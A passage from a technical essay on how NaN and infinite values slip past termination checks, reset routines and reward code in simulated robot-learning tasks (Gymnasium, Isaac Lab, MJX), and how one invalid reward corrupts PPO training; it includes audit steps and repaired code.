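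Two other projects use MuJoCo's MJX. An April 2024 hobbyist notebook by goncalog, in *ai robotics*, adapts MuJoCo's MJX tutorial to teach a humanoid football tricks. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated animals to follow recorded movements.

| Task or function | Condition for ending the episode | NaN | Plus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium Ant v5 | any state value "no longer finite", or height outside [0.2, 1.0] | ends | ends |
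| Gymnasium Hopper v5 | height, torso angle or other state values outside open intervals | ends, except for the x-coordinate | ends, except for the x-coordinate |
| Gymnasium Humanoid v5 | height outside [1.0, 2.0] | ends, for height only | ends, for height only |
| Isaac Gym humanoid, in Rofunc | `obs_buf[:, 0] < termination_height` | continues | continues |
| Isaac Lab, height | `root_pos_w[:, 2] < minimum_height` | continues | continues |
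| Isaac Lab, tilt | `acos(...).abs() > limit_angle` | continues | continues |
| Isaac Lab, joint positions | `any` position above or below its limit | continues | ends |
| Isaac Lab, torques | `~isclose(computed, applied)` | ends | ends |
| MJX notebook by goncalog | `where(z < min_z, 0.0, 1.0)`, then the same for `z > max_z` | continues | ends |
| *MIMIC-MJX* | state contains NaN, or position or pose too far from the reference | ends | ends, for a position |

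The verdicts follow from the conditions and the comparison rule, not from reported failures in these tasks. A fail-open check does harm only if an invalid value reaches it. In standard MuJoCo, the engine's automatic reset usually removes the value first. But every fail-open condition in the table belongs to a task built for GPUs, where an invalid value may remain.

Gymnasium's three rules are fail-closed as documented, but a written description doesn't show how a rule was coded. For example, according to a comment in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, the task ends early if the torso is in an "unacceptable range". Both `not (0.8 <= z <= 2.0)` and `z < 0.8 or z > 2.0` fit that description, but only the first ends the episode when `z` is NaN. The reinforcement-learning library MushroomRL has a Python version of Ant that shows the actual check. *Source code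 for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* tests `np.isfinite(states).all()` and `min_z <= z_pos <= max_z`, and ends the episode unless both are true.

Ant explicitly checks for finite values, whereas Hopper relies on range checks. Most of Hopper's state values must lie strictly between −100 and 100, which excludes NaN and both infinities. The height must be greater than 0.7 and less than infinity. The strict comparison `z < inf` rejects an infinite height, which `z <= inf` would accept.

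Hopper's rule also uses the unclipped velocities. The velocities in the policy's observation are clipped to the range from −10 to 10, so an infinite velocity appears there as an ordinary 10 and would pass a test on the observation.

The documented Hopper rule does not check the x-coordinate, which is the distance travelled. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* does check it, because its range test covers all positions and velocities. Humanoid's rule leaves out much more. It checks only the height, so a NaN in an elbow goes undetected until it has spread to the torso.

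The notebook's termination check isn't fail-closed, despite its variable name. It sets `done` to 1 minus `is_healthy`, so it appears to require health. But `is_healthy` starts at 1 and becomes 0 only when a comparison shows that the torso or the ball is too low or too high, or that the ball is too far from the foot. If the heights and the distance are all NaN, the humanoid counts as healthy.

In Isaac Lab, even a finite state can defeat the tilt check. The function takes the vertical component of gravity in the robot's body frame, reverses its sign and converts it to an angle with the arccosine. An upright robot gives acos(1) = 0, and an upside-down one gives acos(−1) = π. The arccosine is undefined outside the range from −1 to 1, so if rounding turns −1 into −1.0000001, the angle is NaN, the comparison with the limit is false, and the upside-down robot passes. Requiring the reversed component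 to be at least the cosine of the limit would avoid the arccosine, and a NaN would then fail the check instead of passing it.

The torque check in the same file fails closed on NaN, perhaps by accident. It ends the episode if the commanded torque differs from the torque after clipping. `isclose` returns false for NaN, and the check negates that result, so the episode ends. The check can't replace a finiteness test, though, because it also ends every episode in which a motor merely reaches its limit.

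Isaac Lab's contact check has the `max` problem described above. For each body part, it takes the largest contact force in a short history and compares it with a threshold. One NaN in that history hides any excessive force on the same body part, although excessive force on another part still ends the episode.

Settings can disable a check whose code looks sound. UniLab, a library of robot tasks, includes a task for a four-legged robot in which the energy threshold for termination is infinity by default. A test of the form `energy > threshold` is then never true, even for infinite energy. The task also has a setting for 100 "termination grace steps". If these suspend termination at the start of an episode, as the name suggests, they cover the period when a bad starting pose is most likely to make the simulation blow up.

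A change of library can also replace the termination code. Brax is a physics engine and reinforcement-learning library. Since version 0.13.0, its developers have maintained only its training code, and they direct users of its ready-made tasks to MuJoCo Playground. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) includes walking tasks for five humanoids, including the Unitree G1 and the Berkeley Humanoid. A team that moves from Brax to MuJoCo Playground has to audit its termination conditions again, even if the robot and the training algorithm stay the same.

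### What a missed NaN earns before the time limit

If the fall check misses a NaN, the episode usually runs until the time limit, because the step counter is an integer that the NaN doesn't affect. The episode then counts as truncated, so a learning algorithm treats the robot as if it could have kept walking. Isaac Gym's humanoid task combines falls and time limits in a single reset flag, so a log of that flag would not distinguish them.

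Meanwhile, the robot may keep collecting its bonus for being healthy. Gymnasium's Humanoid earns 5 per healthy step, and an episode lasts up to 1000 steps. Suppose its height rule were fail-open and the state became invalid after 100 steps. The robot would have earned 500 in bonuses by then and could earn another 4,500 by the time limit, while a robot that fell at the same moment would earn nothing more.

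The humanoid receives the bonus only if the rest of the reward is finite, because a NaN in the forward-speed term makes the whole sum NaN. But some code, covered in the next section, replaces an invalid speed with zero, which preserves the bonus. The largest possible penalty for motor effort in this task is about 0.27 per step, so a humanoid with no valid speed would still earn more than 4.7 per step.

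If the check has no upper limit, finite values can also earn the bonus. An object that starts inside the floor can leave it at 200 m/s, as in the previous section's example. Without air resistance, a humanoid launched upwards at that speed stays in the air for about 41 seconds. Isaac Gym's fall check tests only for a low torso, and its progress reward ignores height, so the task would keep adding its alive reward of 2 per step throughout the flight.

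Gymnasium changed its bonus in version 5 of these tasks, which the Farama Foundation, the organisation behind the library, released with Gymnasium 1.0.0. Previously, Ant, Hopper and Humanoid paid the bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. Now they pay it only on healthy steps, and the Farama Foundation reports faster learning as a result. MushroomRL's Hopper still uses a formula with the old effect:

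```
(is_healthy or terminate_when_unhealthy) * healthy_reward
```

`terminate_when_unhealthy` is true by default, so the expression in brackets is always true. The surplus is small as long as termination works, because the episode ends at the first unhealthy step. For Humanoid, it was at most 5 per episode.

The change makes the health test more important because its result now determines both whether the episode continues and whether the robot gets its bonus. A fail-open test gives the robot the bonus at every step it spends in an invalid state, which a fail-closed test would prevent. Isaac Gym's code uses the comparison `obs_buf[:, 0] < termination_height` twice, once to replace a fallen robot's reward with a penalty and once to request a reset. If a developer fixes only the second comparison, a NaN state ends the episode but doesn't trigger the penalty.

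### NaN that survives a reset

Ending the episode is not enough if the NaN carries over into the next one. A reset typically overwrites joint positions and velocities, but a simulated task stores much more. In Rofunc's copy of the Isaac Gym humanoid, the reset routine overwrites the joint and body states, two stored values for the progress reward, the step counter and the reset flag, but not the last actions, which make up 21 of the 108 numbers in the observation.

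Suppose one environment has become invalid and the policy network returns NaN actions for NaN observations. The code then runs as follows:

1. At the time limit, the reset routine puts the robot back on its feet with valid positions and velocities.
2. The task computes the first observation of the new episode, which still contains the 21 NaN actions from the old one.
3. The policy returns NaN again, and the task applies it to the joints as forces.
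4. The physics state becomes invalid, the fall check misses it, and the episode runs to the time limit.

That environment would never recover. Many training programs would crash on the NaN actions first, as in the mjlab example, so the loop can occur only in a program that keeps running despite them. Setting the stored actions to zero in the reset routine would end the loop.

The solver's warm start, its first guess from the previous step, can carry a NaN forward regardless of what the policy does. If the guess is NaN, the new accelerations are NaN too, and the engine saves them as the next step's guess. mjlab's list of what to record before each step also includes the actuators' internal state, if the model has any, and a reset has to restore that too.

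How long a leftover NaN lasts depends on how the program stores it. In a history buffer that keeps the last ten values, it disappears after ten steps. In a running average such as `avg = 0.9 * avg + 0.1 * new`, which programmers use to smooth actions or sensor readings, it stays until something overwrites the average. In Isaac Lab's contact check, a NaN in a body part's force history would disable the threshold for that part until the NaN moved out of the buffer.

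The arithmetic of the reset can also preserve a NaN. When only some environments need a reset, a programmer may blend the old and new states with a flag that is 1 for the environments to reset:

```
x = done * x_start + (1 - done) * x    # NaN survives
x = where(done, x_start, x)            # NaN is replaced
```

Both lines do the same thing for ordinary numbers. If the state is NaN, the first line adds 0 × NaN to the starting value, which gives NaN, while the second selects the starting value and discards the old state.

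An invalid state can also disappear before the task code checks for it. Ant and Humanoid run five physics steps between checks and Hopper runs four, so in a 1000-step Ant episode the task code checks only 1000 of the 5000 physics states. If the engine doesn't correct invalid values, a late check will usually still find a NaN in the state, because NaNs rarely disappear on their own. However, MuJoCo's automatic reset may remove the NaN before the check. A large finite jump can also appear and disappear between two checks.

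Keeping a history of the intermediate values, as Isaac Lab's contact check does, covers these gaps. The check should then require every value in the history to be within its limit, for the reason given above about `max`.

### Auditing a task's conditions

An audit of a task's termination and reset code needs no training run, and for most tasks a short script can do it:

1. List every condition that can end an episode, withhold a bonus or trigger a reset, including those in shared libraries. Note the version of each and any setting that can disable it, such as an infinite threshold, a grace period or `terminate_when_unhealthy`.
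2. Start from a healthy state and replace one number at a time with NaN, plus infinity and minus infinity. Hopper has six positions and six velocities, which makes 36 cases. Test derived quantities such as torso height separately, because the code may calculate them earlier or later than the state.
3. Pass each altered state directly to the function that decides. Calling the physics engine first could trigger an automatic reset and hide the result.
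4. Record the verdict for each case as "ends" or "continues". Every "continues" is a fail-open case for that variable, even if another condition would probably catch the spreading NaN a step later.
5. Put NaN into every stored array, including past actions, histories, averages and the solver's warm start. Run the reset routine, take one step with valid actions, and list every array that still contains a non-finite value.

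## Checking reward code

Reward code often uses functions that turn an infinity or a NaN back into an ordinary number, such as caps, thresholds and decaying exponentials. A reward is usually a sum of terms, so if a NaN remains in any term, the whole reward is NaN. That should be easier to notice than a broken termination check, which can only return true or false. Reward code can also produce a NaN from a healthy state, and checks on the physics won't find it.

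### Terms that leave the finite range

These terms are common in walking and reaching tasks. Array libraries such as NumPy, PyTorch and JAX return these results. In Python's own `math` module, `log(0)` and `acos(1.1)` stop the program with an error instead.

| Term | Typical code | When it leaves the finite range |
|---|---|---|
| Squared speed or torque | `-0.001 * u**2` | −inf if u exceeds 1.8 × 10^19 (32-bit) or 1.3 × 10^154 (64-bit) |
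| Growing exponential | `-exp(k * error)` | −inf if the exponent exceeds 88.7 (32-bit) or 709.8 (64-bit) |
| Logarithm of distance | `-log(d)` | inf if d is 0, NaN if d is negative |
| Inverse distance | `1 / d` | inf if d is 0 |
| Speed from elapsed time | `(x - x_old) / dt` | inf if dt is 0, or NaN if the robot has not moved either |
| Direction | `v / norm(v)` | NaN if v is zero or has an infinite component |
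| Angle between unit vectors | `acos(dot(a, b))` | NaN if rounding lifts the dot product above 1 |

Inverse distances, logarithms, directions and angles can produce infinity or NaN even when the simulation is working correctly, often at the moment the robot succeeds, whereas squares overflow only after the physics has gone badly wrong. When a robot hand is exactly on its target, the inverse distance is infinite and the direction to the target is 0/0, which is NaN. When a gripper is perfectly aligned with an object, rounding can make the angle between them NaN instead of zero. Rounding can also produce NaN in Isaac Lab's tilt check when a robot is upside down.

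Reward code can make distances of exactly zero common. Suppose a task ignores the last two centimetres by computing `d = max(d - 0.02, 0)`. `d` is then zero throughout that zone, and a term of `1 / d` is infinite at every step the hand is there. Adding a small constant, as in `1 / (d + 0.01)`, caps the term at 100.

The usual fix for rounding errors in the angle calculation is to clip the dot product to the range from −1 to 1 before taking the arccosine. But clipping also turns a dot product of positive infinity into 1, which means perfect alignment, so the code should check that the vectors are finite before it clips.

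Progress rewards often divide by time. In *Isaacgym preview 4 actor root state returns nans with isaacgymenvs-style task*, a forum post about a simulator that returned NaN for a robot's position, the user's code sets each environment's starting "potential" to −10 divided by the time step. In tasks of this kind, the potential is typically minus the distance to the target, divided by the time step, and the reward is the change in potential since the last step. Dividing by the time step is safe because it is a fixed setting, but the subtraction gives NaN if the distance is infinite on two successive steps, because inf − inf is NaN.

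Measuring elapsed time from the simulation clock adds another risk, because MuJoCo's automatic reset sets that clock back. Suppose a robot has walked 6 metres in 3 seconds when the simulation blows up, and the reset returns the robot to the start and the clock to 0.002 seconds. The position has changed by −6 metres and the clock by −2.998 seconds, so the computed speed is +2.0 metres per second and the reward for that step looks like the reward for steady walking.

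Compilation can also change whether a term overflows. JAX's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* gives the example of log(exp(x)) at x = 100, which returns infinity when run one operation at a time because exp(100) is too large for the 32-bit format. The compiled version returns 100 because the compiler removes the two functions, which cancel. Compilation helps here, but a developer who tests a reward uncompiled has not tested the version that will run in training.

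### Exponentials and thresholds

Many tasks reward accuracy with `exp(-error)`, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. An infinite error gives exactly 0, and a NaN error gives NaN. Zero is a reasonable score for a hopeless state, but it is finite, so a later test for finite values won't detect the infinite error.

Penalties behind a threshold do the opposite, because they respond to infinity and miss NaN:

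| Term | error = 0.1 | error = inf | error = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exp(-error)` | 0.90 | 0 | NaN |
| `-10 if error > 0.5 else 0` | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| `-10 if not (error <= 0.5) else 0` | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| `1 if error <= 0.5 else 0` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `0 if error > 0.5 else 1` | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A penalty applied only "if error > limit" is skipped when the error is NaN, because the comparison is false. NaN can also earn a bonus. The code in the last two rows gives the same bonus for every real error, but the code in the last row also gives it for NaN. As with termination, the code should give a bonus or waive a penalty only if the state passes a comparison that is true for every good state.

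When a reward combines an exponential term with a threshold term, a NaN in the error still makes the whole reward NaN, because the exponential of NaN is NaN. If a developer then removes or masks the exponential term, the reward depends only on the threshold term, which gives the invalid state the reward for a good one.

### Minimum, maximum and clip

Reward code uses minimum and maximum to cap speeds and to penalise only the excess over a limit, as in `-max(0, force - limit)`. Whether such a term keeps a NaN depends on the function, and sometimes on the order of its inputs:

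| Function | maximum of NaN and 5 | maximum of 5 and NaN |
|---|---|---|
| Python `max` | NaN | 5 |
| MuJoCo's maximum macro | 5 | NaN |
| `maximum` in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX | NaN | NaN |
| Java `Math.max` | NaN | NaN |
| `fmax` in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX | 5 | 5 |
| C `fmax` | 5 | 5 |
| CUDA `fmaxf` | 5 | 5 |

When an input is NaN, the result of Python's built-in `max` and `min` depends on the order of the inputs, because each function keeps the first value and replaces it only when a comparison is true. Sweeney (2021) gives rough code for `min` that works this way, and `max` follows the same pattern. Belopolsky (2011) reported the behaviour as a bug in *Issue11986*, arguing that nothing could justify a result that depends on input order. Python's developers closed the report as "not a bug" because the functions guarantee nothing for values without a total ordering. Python 3.15 adds `math.fmax`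 and `math.fmin`, which ignore a NaN if the other value is a number.

The array libraries offer both rules under different names. When one input is NaN, NumPy's `maximum` returns the NaN, while its `fmax` returns the other value. JAX follows the same convention, and its `fmax` returns minus infinity when it compares minus infinity with NaN, so ignoring the NaN does not guarantee a finite result. According to PyTorch's *torch.fmax*, that function differs from `torch.maximum` only in how it handles NaN, and mlverse's *torch_maximum*, which documents the same operation for R, confirms that `torch.maximum` returns the NaN.

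Maximum functions in lower-level languages mostly ignore NaN. cppreference, a reference for C and C++, describes `fmax` as treating NaN as missing data, and NVIDIA's *__nv_fmaxf* gives the same rule for code on its graphics processors. A team might write the force penalty above with PyTorch's `maximum` and later rewrite it in CUDA for speed. A NaN force would give a NaN reward in the PyTorch version but no penalty in the CUDA version, where the maximum of 0 and NaN is 0.

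The two rules exist because programmers want NaNs treated in different ways. Chen (2017), in *The Removal/Demotion of MinNum and MaxNum Operations from IEEE 754™-2018*, attributes the disagreement to the possibility that a NaN is either the most or the least important element of a list. A NaN among survey answers may just mark a missing answer, but among contact forces from a simulator it usually means that the simulation has failed. The rule that returns NaN is therefore the safer default for rewards.

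The 2008 edition of IEEE 754 contained operations called minNum and maxNum, which return the number if the other input is a quiet NaN, the kind that ordinary arithmetic produces. If the other input is a signaling NaN, they return a quiet NaN. This made the result depend on grouping, as Chen shows with two calculations on the same three values:

```
minNum(1, minNum(1, sNaN)) = minNum(1, qNaN) = 1
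minNum(minNum(1, 1), sNaN) = minNum(1, sNaN) = qNaN
```

Parallel programs group values in whatever order suits the hardware, so the maximum of values that include a signaling NaN could vary between runs or be wrong. Chen notes that one instruction on ARMv8.2 processors returns 2 as the maximum of 1, 2, 3 and a signaling NaN. The instruction compares the values in pairs. Comparing 3 with the signaling NaN produces a quiet NaN, which the final comparison ignores, so the 3 is lost.

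The 2019 edition replaced these operations with minimum and maximum, which return NaN if either input is NaN, and minimumNumber and maximumNumber, which return the number. *Use MIN/MAX_EXPR for min/max intrinsics* (2018), a thread on the GCC compiler's mailing list, explains that minimumNumber still reports an invalid operation for a signaling NaN but returns the number anyway. The result therefore no longer depends on how the operations are grouped.

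Programmers writing reward code can now choose either rule by name. According to the C FP group's *N2711* (2021), the new operations supersede `fmin` and `fmax` and are part of C23, the 2023 version of the C language. But existing functions kept their old behaviour. In *Minmax function alongside min and max*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant points out that the standard gives no guidance on which rule Python's `min` and `max` should follow.

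Processors and compilers also vary in how their minimum and maximum operations handle NaN. According to Chen's survey, IBM's Power processors have a 32-bit maximum instruction that returns NaN when given a number and a NaN, and a 64-bit one that returns the number. LLVM, a compiler toolkit that many languages use, has three different sets of these operations, and *A consistent set of semantics for the floating-point minimum and maximum operations* describes a running dispute over what they should do. A one-line test on the target machine, with a NaN in each argument position, is more reliable than going by the function's name.

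A clip function limits a value to a range, and programmers often build one from a minimum and a maximum. With Python's built-in functions, four versions of a clip to the range from −1 to 1 give three different results for NaN:

| Code | x = inf | x = NaN |
|---|---|---|
| `max(-1, min(1, x))` | 1 | 1 |
| `min(1, max(-1, x))` | 1 | −1 |
| `max(min(x, 1), -1)` | 1 | NaN |
| `min(max(x, -1), 1)` | 1 | NaN |

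The first version is the most dangerous because it turns an undefined reward into the highest possible one. The inner `min(1, x)` returns 1 because NaN is not less than 1, and the outer `max` then compares two ordinary numbers. With C's `fmin` and `fmax`, the order of the arguments doesn't matter, but the order of the calls does. Taking the minimum first turns NaN into 1, while taking the maximum first turns it into −1.

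Library clip functions generally return NaN when given NaN. NumPy defines `clip` through its NaN-preserving `minimum` and `maximum`. JAX's `lax.clamp` returns the lower bound if x is below it, the upper bound if x is above it, and x otherwise, so a NaN x is returned unchanged. Data APIs' *clip*, part of a common standard for Python array libraries, requires the result to be NaN if the value or either bound is NaN. But implementations have differed by device. PyTorch's version for Apple's graphics processors clamped NaN to an ordinary number until *Fix torch.clamp in MPS to handle NaN correctly* corrected it.

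Clipping a reward hides infinity even if it preserves NaN. A speed reward clipped at 2 returns 2 for both an infinite speed and a speed of 10^9 metres per second.

### Running maxima

Some rewards depend on the worst value in an episode, such as the hardest impact. The code usually keeps a running maximum:

```
worst = 0
for f in forces:
    if f > worst: worst = f
```

A NaN is never greater than anything, so this loop never records one. If the forces are 120, 300, NaN and NaN, the result is 300, and nothing shows that half the measurements were invalid. If every force is NaN, the result is 0. A reward of `-0.01 * worst` then gives the broken run the same score as a run where the robot touched nothing.

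If the code starts the maximum at the first force instead of zero, and that force is NaN, the result stays NaN even if the next force is 5,000 newtons, because no number compares as greater than NaN. The NaN result at least marks the run as invalid, but the code still misses a NaN in any later position.

Changing the condition to `if not (f <= worst)` makes a running maximum worse, even though it follows the rule for termination checks of accepting only what passes a positive test. With forces of 300, NaN and 10, the loop records 300, then NaN. Because `10 <= NaN` is false, it then replaces the NaN with 10, losing both the NaN and the true maximum.

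A maximum that returns NaN when either input is NaN, such as `worst = np.maximum(worst, f)`, avoids this, because `worst` then stays NaN for the rest of the episode. The code that reads `worst` must check for NaN explicitly, since `worst > limit` would be false. Keeping the original loop and counting the non-finite measurements in a separate integer is often more useful. The log then shows both the hardest valid impact and how many measurements the maximum leaves out.

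### Masking functions

Masking replaces a non-finite value with an ordinary number so that the computation can continue. The usual tool is `nan_to_num`, available in both NumPy and PyTorch. By default, it replaces NaN with 0, infinity with the largest finite number the data type can hold, and minus infinity with the corresponding negative number. The largest finite number is about 1.8 × 10^308 in 64-bit format and about 3.4 × 10^38 in 32-bit format.

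An infinite reward therefore becomes an enormous finite one, which passes a test for finite values. It may not stay finite, either. Two rewards of 3.4 × 10^38 add up to infinity in 32-bit arithmetic, so a single episode with two masked steps can have an infinite total. And if the task code masks a reward with NumPy in 64-bit format and the learning code then converts it to 32-bit, the conversion overflows and the infinity returns. (The next section follows such a score into the learner.)

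Whether zero is a neutral replacement for NaN depends on the other rewards in the task. Suppose the reward at each step of a reaching task is minus the distance from the hand to the target. Every valid reward is then zero or less, and the hand gets zero only when it is exactly on the target. The default mask replaces NaN with zero, so a hand whose position is NaN gets the highest possible reward at every step.

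Where the mask is applied also matters. Suppose a walking robot's reward is its speed plus a bonus of 5 for being healthy, and the speed is NaN. If the code masks the sum, the reward is 0. If it masks only the speed, the reward is 5, which is how the invalid humanoid in the previous section could keep earning reward until the time limit.

Both functions accept other replacements, so a programmer can write `nan_to_num(r, nan=-20, posinf=-20, neginf=-20)` to give every non-finite reward the same low score. The program should record which values were non-finite before it replaces them, because the replacements look like ordinary values. Stable-Baselines3's `VecCheckNan` wrapper, for example, checks actions, observations and rewards for invalid values, but it can't detect a NaN that the task code has already turned into zero.

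Unity's ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in a game engine, is stricter and raises an exception when code tries to add NaN to the reward. In *About MA-POCA training agents, the results is so bad*, a user reports training that stopped making sense and an exception with the message "NaN increment passed to AddReward". The exception showed where the NaN came from, which a mask would have concealed.

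### When where gives a NaN gradient

Some training and planning methods differentiate the reward, meaning they compute how a small change in the state or action would change it. Libraries such as JAX and PyTorch do this automatically by applying the chain rule backwards through every operation. The reward can then be finite while its gradient is NaN. This doesn't affect algorithms that use only the reward's value.

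The usual cause is a `where` that was meant to avoid an undefined value. JAX's FAQ has this example:

```
def my_log(x):
    return jnp.where(x > 0., jnp.log(x), 0.)
```

At x = 0 the function returns 0, as intended, but its gradient is NaN. The library computes both branches and then selects one. Going backwards, it sends a gradient of 1 into the selected branch and 0 into the other, and adds up what comes back. If m is 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise, the gradient of `where(condition, a(x), b(x))` is

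m × a′(x) + (1 − m) × b′(x).

Here m is 0 and a′(x) is 1/0, which is infinity, and 0 × inf is NaN. The previous section recommended `where` over multiplying by a flag because multiplication keeps a NaN that selection would discard, but `where` itself leads to that multiplication in the backward pass.

In *Gradients of torch.where*, Thomas works through a similar case in PyTorch. One branch computes 0/x and the other returns x, and at x = 0 the code selects the second. The branches correctly receive gradients of 0 and 1, respectively. But 0 times the derivative of 0/x is NaN, so the total, NaN + 1, is also NaN. On the same forum, Frank calls this a known issue with no simple fix and recommends keeping invalid values out of the unselected branch.

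The repair is a second `where` inside the function, which replaces the dangerous input before the function receives it. A reaching reward needs this for the distance to its target. If s is the sum of the squared coordinate differences, the distance is √s, and its derivative, 1/(2√s), is infinite when the hand reaches the target:

```
d = where(s > 0, sqrt(s), 0)                    # NaN gradient at s = 0
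d = where(s > 0, sqrt(where(s > 0, s, 1)), 0)   # gradient 0 at s = 0
```

In the second line, the unused branch computes the square root of 1. The value is wrong, but its derivative is finite, so multiplying that derivative by 0 gives 0. For every positive s, both lines return the same distance and gradient. A test of the reward's value can't distinguish them, so a test for a differentiable reward must also check the gradient at the target and at every other point where the code switches branches.

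### One reward before and after repair

This made-up example combines several of these faults. A robot moves along a straight track towards a flag at the 5-metre mark. Its reward is up to 1 for being close to the flag plus up to 2 for speed, minus a penalty for motor effort. It loses 5 if it strays more than 10 metres from the flag.

```
def reward(x, v, torque):
    error  = abs(5.0 - x)
    close  = np.nan_to_num(np.exp(-error))
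    speed  = min(2.0, v)
    effort = -0.001 * torque**2
    stray  = -5.0 if error > 10.0 else 0.0
    return close + speed + effort + stray
```

The table shows the results for four states, all with a torque of 10. In the last state, the velocity is also NaN, because in a blow-up like the spring's, the velocity becomes NaN one step before the position.

| | Normal | Too far away | Infinite velocity | NaN position |
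|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x (m) | 4 | −7 | 4 | NaN |
| Velocity v (m/s) | 1.2 | 1.2 | inf | NaN |
| `close` | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0 |
| `speed` | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| `effort` | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| `stray` | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward before repair | 1.47 | −3.90 | 2.27 | 1.90 |
| Reward after repair | 1.47 | −3.90 | −20 | −20 |

Before the repair, both broken states earn more than the normal one, and every reward is an ordinary finite number. The cap turns the infinite velocity into the maximum speed bonus. For the NaN position, three faults combine: the mask replaces the closeness term with 0, Python's `min(2.0, v)` returns 2.0, and the penalty for straying doesn't apply because its comparison is false. (Whether an agent could learn to exploit this is a matter for a later section.)

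Fixing one line is not enough. With `min(v, 2.0)`, the NaN velocity would make the reward NaN, but the infinite velocity would still earn 2.27. If the developer then moved the mask from the closeness term to the total, the NaN position would earn 0, which is still much better than the −3.90 for a robot that is too far away.

The repair tests the inputs before any term can hide them:

```
def checked_reward(x, v, torque):
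    ok = abs(x) <= 100 and abs(v) <= 5 and abs(torque) <= 50
    if not ok:
        return -20.0, False
    total = reward(x, v, torque)
    if not np.isfinite(total):
        raise ValueError("reward not finite")
    return total, True
```

Each comparison is false for NaN and for both infinities. The limits also exclude finite values that this robot could never reach, such as a speed of 10^9 metres per second. Within these limits, the lowest possible reward is about −12.5 (a speed of −5, an effort term of −2.5 and the penalty of 5), so −20 is lower than the reward for any valid step. The second return value signals the calling code to end the episode.

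The test on the total catches the opposite fault, a term that produces a non-finite value from a valid state. Suppose a colleague later adds `0.1 / error` to reward precision. At x = 5 the inputs are valid but `error` is zero, and if x is a NumPy number the new term is infinite. Giving −20 here would punish the robot for reaching the flag when the mistake is in the reward formula, so the function raises an exception instead. The developer should also remove `nan_to_num` from the original function, because it could hide a NaN from this test.

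## What one invalid score does to training and search

The effect of a NaN reward that nothing has caught or masked depends on how the optimizer uses its scores. An algorithm that averages scores usually loses its whole policy within one update, while one that only ranks them can keep running normally and pick the NaN as the best score.

### From one reward to every weight

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy for a while, estimate which actions turned out better than expected, and adjust the policy network's weights to make those actions more likely. The usual one in robotics is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a four-legged robot on a single graphics processor. One of their batch sizes was 98,304 samples, which 4,096 robots produce in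 24 steps. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) lists Isaac Lab, MuJoCo Playground and Genesis among the simulation frameworks that include the PPO library from this work.

Say one of the 4,096 robots gets a NaN reward at its 20th step, and every other number in the batch is valid.

The NaN first spreads backwards in time. An action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so the discounted return of step t is r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, with γ slightly below 1. The discount shrinks a distant reward, but a fraction of NaN is still NaN. PPO works with the advantage, which is how much better an action did than a second network, the critic, had predicted. The code in *Generalised Advantage Estimation* computes it from the last step back to the first:

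δ_t = r_t + γ(1 − d_t)V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ(1 − d_t)A_{t+1}

Here V is the critic's prediction, λ is another number between 0 and 1, and d_t is 1 if an episode ended at step t. The robot's first 20 advantages are all NaN. The factor (1 − d_t) should keep one episode's advantages from affecting another's, but 0 × NaN is NaN. So if the robot fell at step 8 and started again, the advantages for steps 1 to 8 are NaN too.

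Normalisation then spreads the NaN to the other robots. The program subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Both are NaN, so all 98,304 advantages become NaN. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* normalises within smaller minibatches, which barely helps. With four minibatches of 24,576, the chance that the first contains none of the 20 bad samples is about 0.3 per cent, and even then they appear in a later minibatch of the same pass. Turning normalisation off doesn't help either, because the loss is an average over the minibatch, and one NaN makes the average NaN.

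The gradient of a NaN loss is NaN for almost every weight, and gradient clipping, a safeguard against oversized updates, makes the remaining gradients NaN too. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.clip_grad* computes one norm for all the gradients together and multiplies each one by the smaller of 1 and max_norm / (norm + 10^−6). If the norm is NaN, so is the multiplier, and even a gradient of zero becomes NaN. The function can raise an error instead, but this option is off by default.

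The optimizer uses each gradient to update a weight, so a NaN gradient makes that weight NaN. Adam, a common optimizer, also keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, and these become NaN as well. If a program restores the old weights but not Adam's averages, the weights will become NaN again at the next update.

| Stage | What is NaN |
|---|---|
| Rewards | 1 of 98,304 |
| Advantages | 20 of 98,304 |
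| Normalised advantages | all 98,304 |
| Loss | the whole value |
| Gradients after clipping | all |
| Weights and Adam's averages | all |

PPO's other safeguards don't stop this. The clipping that stabilizes training limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones, not the size of the advantage. Stable-Baselines3 also has an optional early stop for when the policy has changed too much, but its measure of change doesn't include the reward, so it looks normal until the weights are NaN. The measure would then be NaN too, and the `>` comparison that triggers the stop would be false.

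### Rewards that are finite but huge

A masked infinity or a blow-up caught early can give a reward that is finite but absurdly large. Put such a reward at the same 20th step, with γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and ordinary advantages of around 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, with normalisation over the whole batch, the size of the reward decides what happens:

| Reward at step 20 | Standard deviation | Normalised advantages |
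|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | about 9,000 | 111 for the action at step 20, 35 to 105 for the 19 before it, about −0.01 for the rest |
| 10^20 | inf | 0 for all samples |
| 3.4 × 10^38 | inf | NaN for all samples |
| NaN | NaN | NaN for all samples |

The reward of a million is the most worrying because the program keeps running and 20 actions look far better than the other 98,284, whose differences from one another shrink to about 0.0001. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever that robot was doing before the blow-up.

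A score of 10^20 makes the squared deviations overflow, so dividing by the standard deviation sets every advantage to zero and the policy learns nothing from the batch. The critic's loss, which is also a square, becomes infinite. `nan_to_num` replaces infinity with the largest finite 32-bit number, but this only delays the NaN by a few lines of code. The sum of the 20 advantages still overflows, so the mean is infinite and the normalised values are −inf divided by inf, which is NaN.

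### Running statistics that never recover

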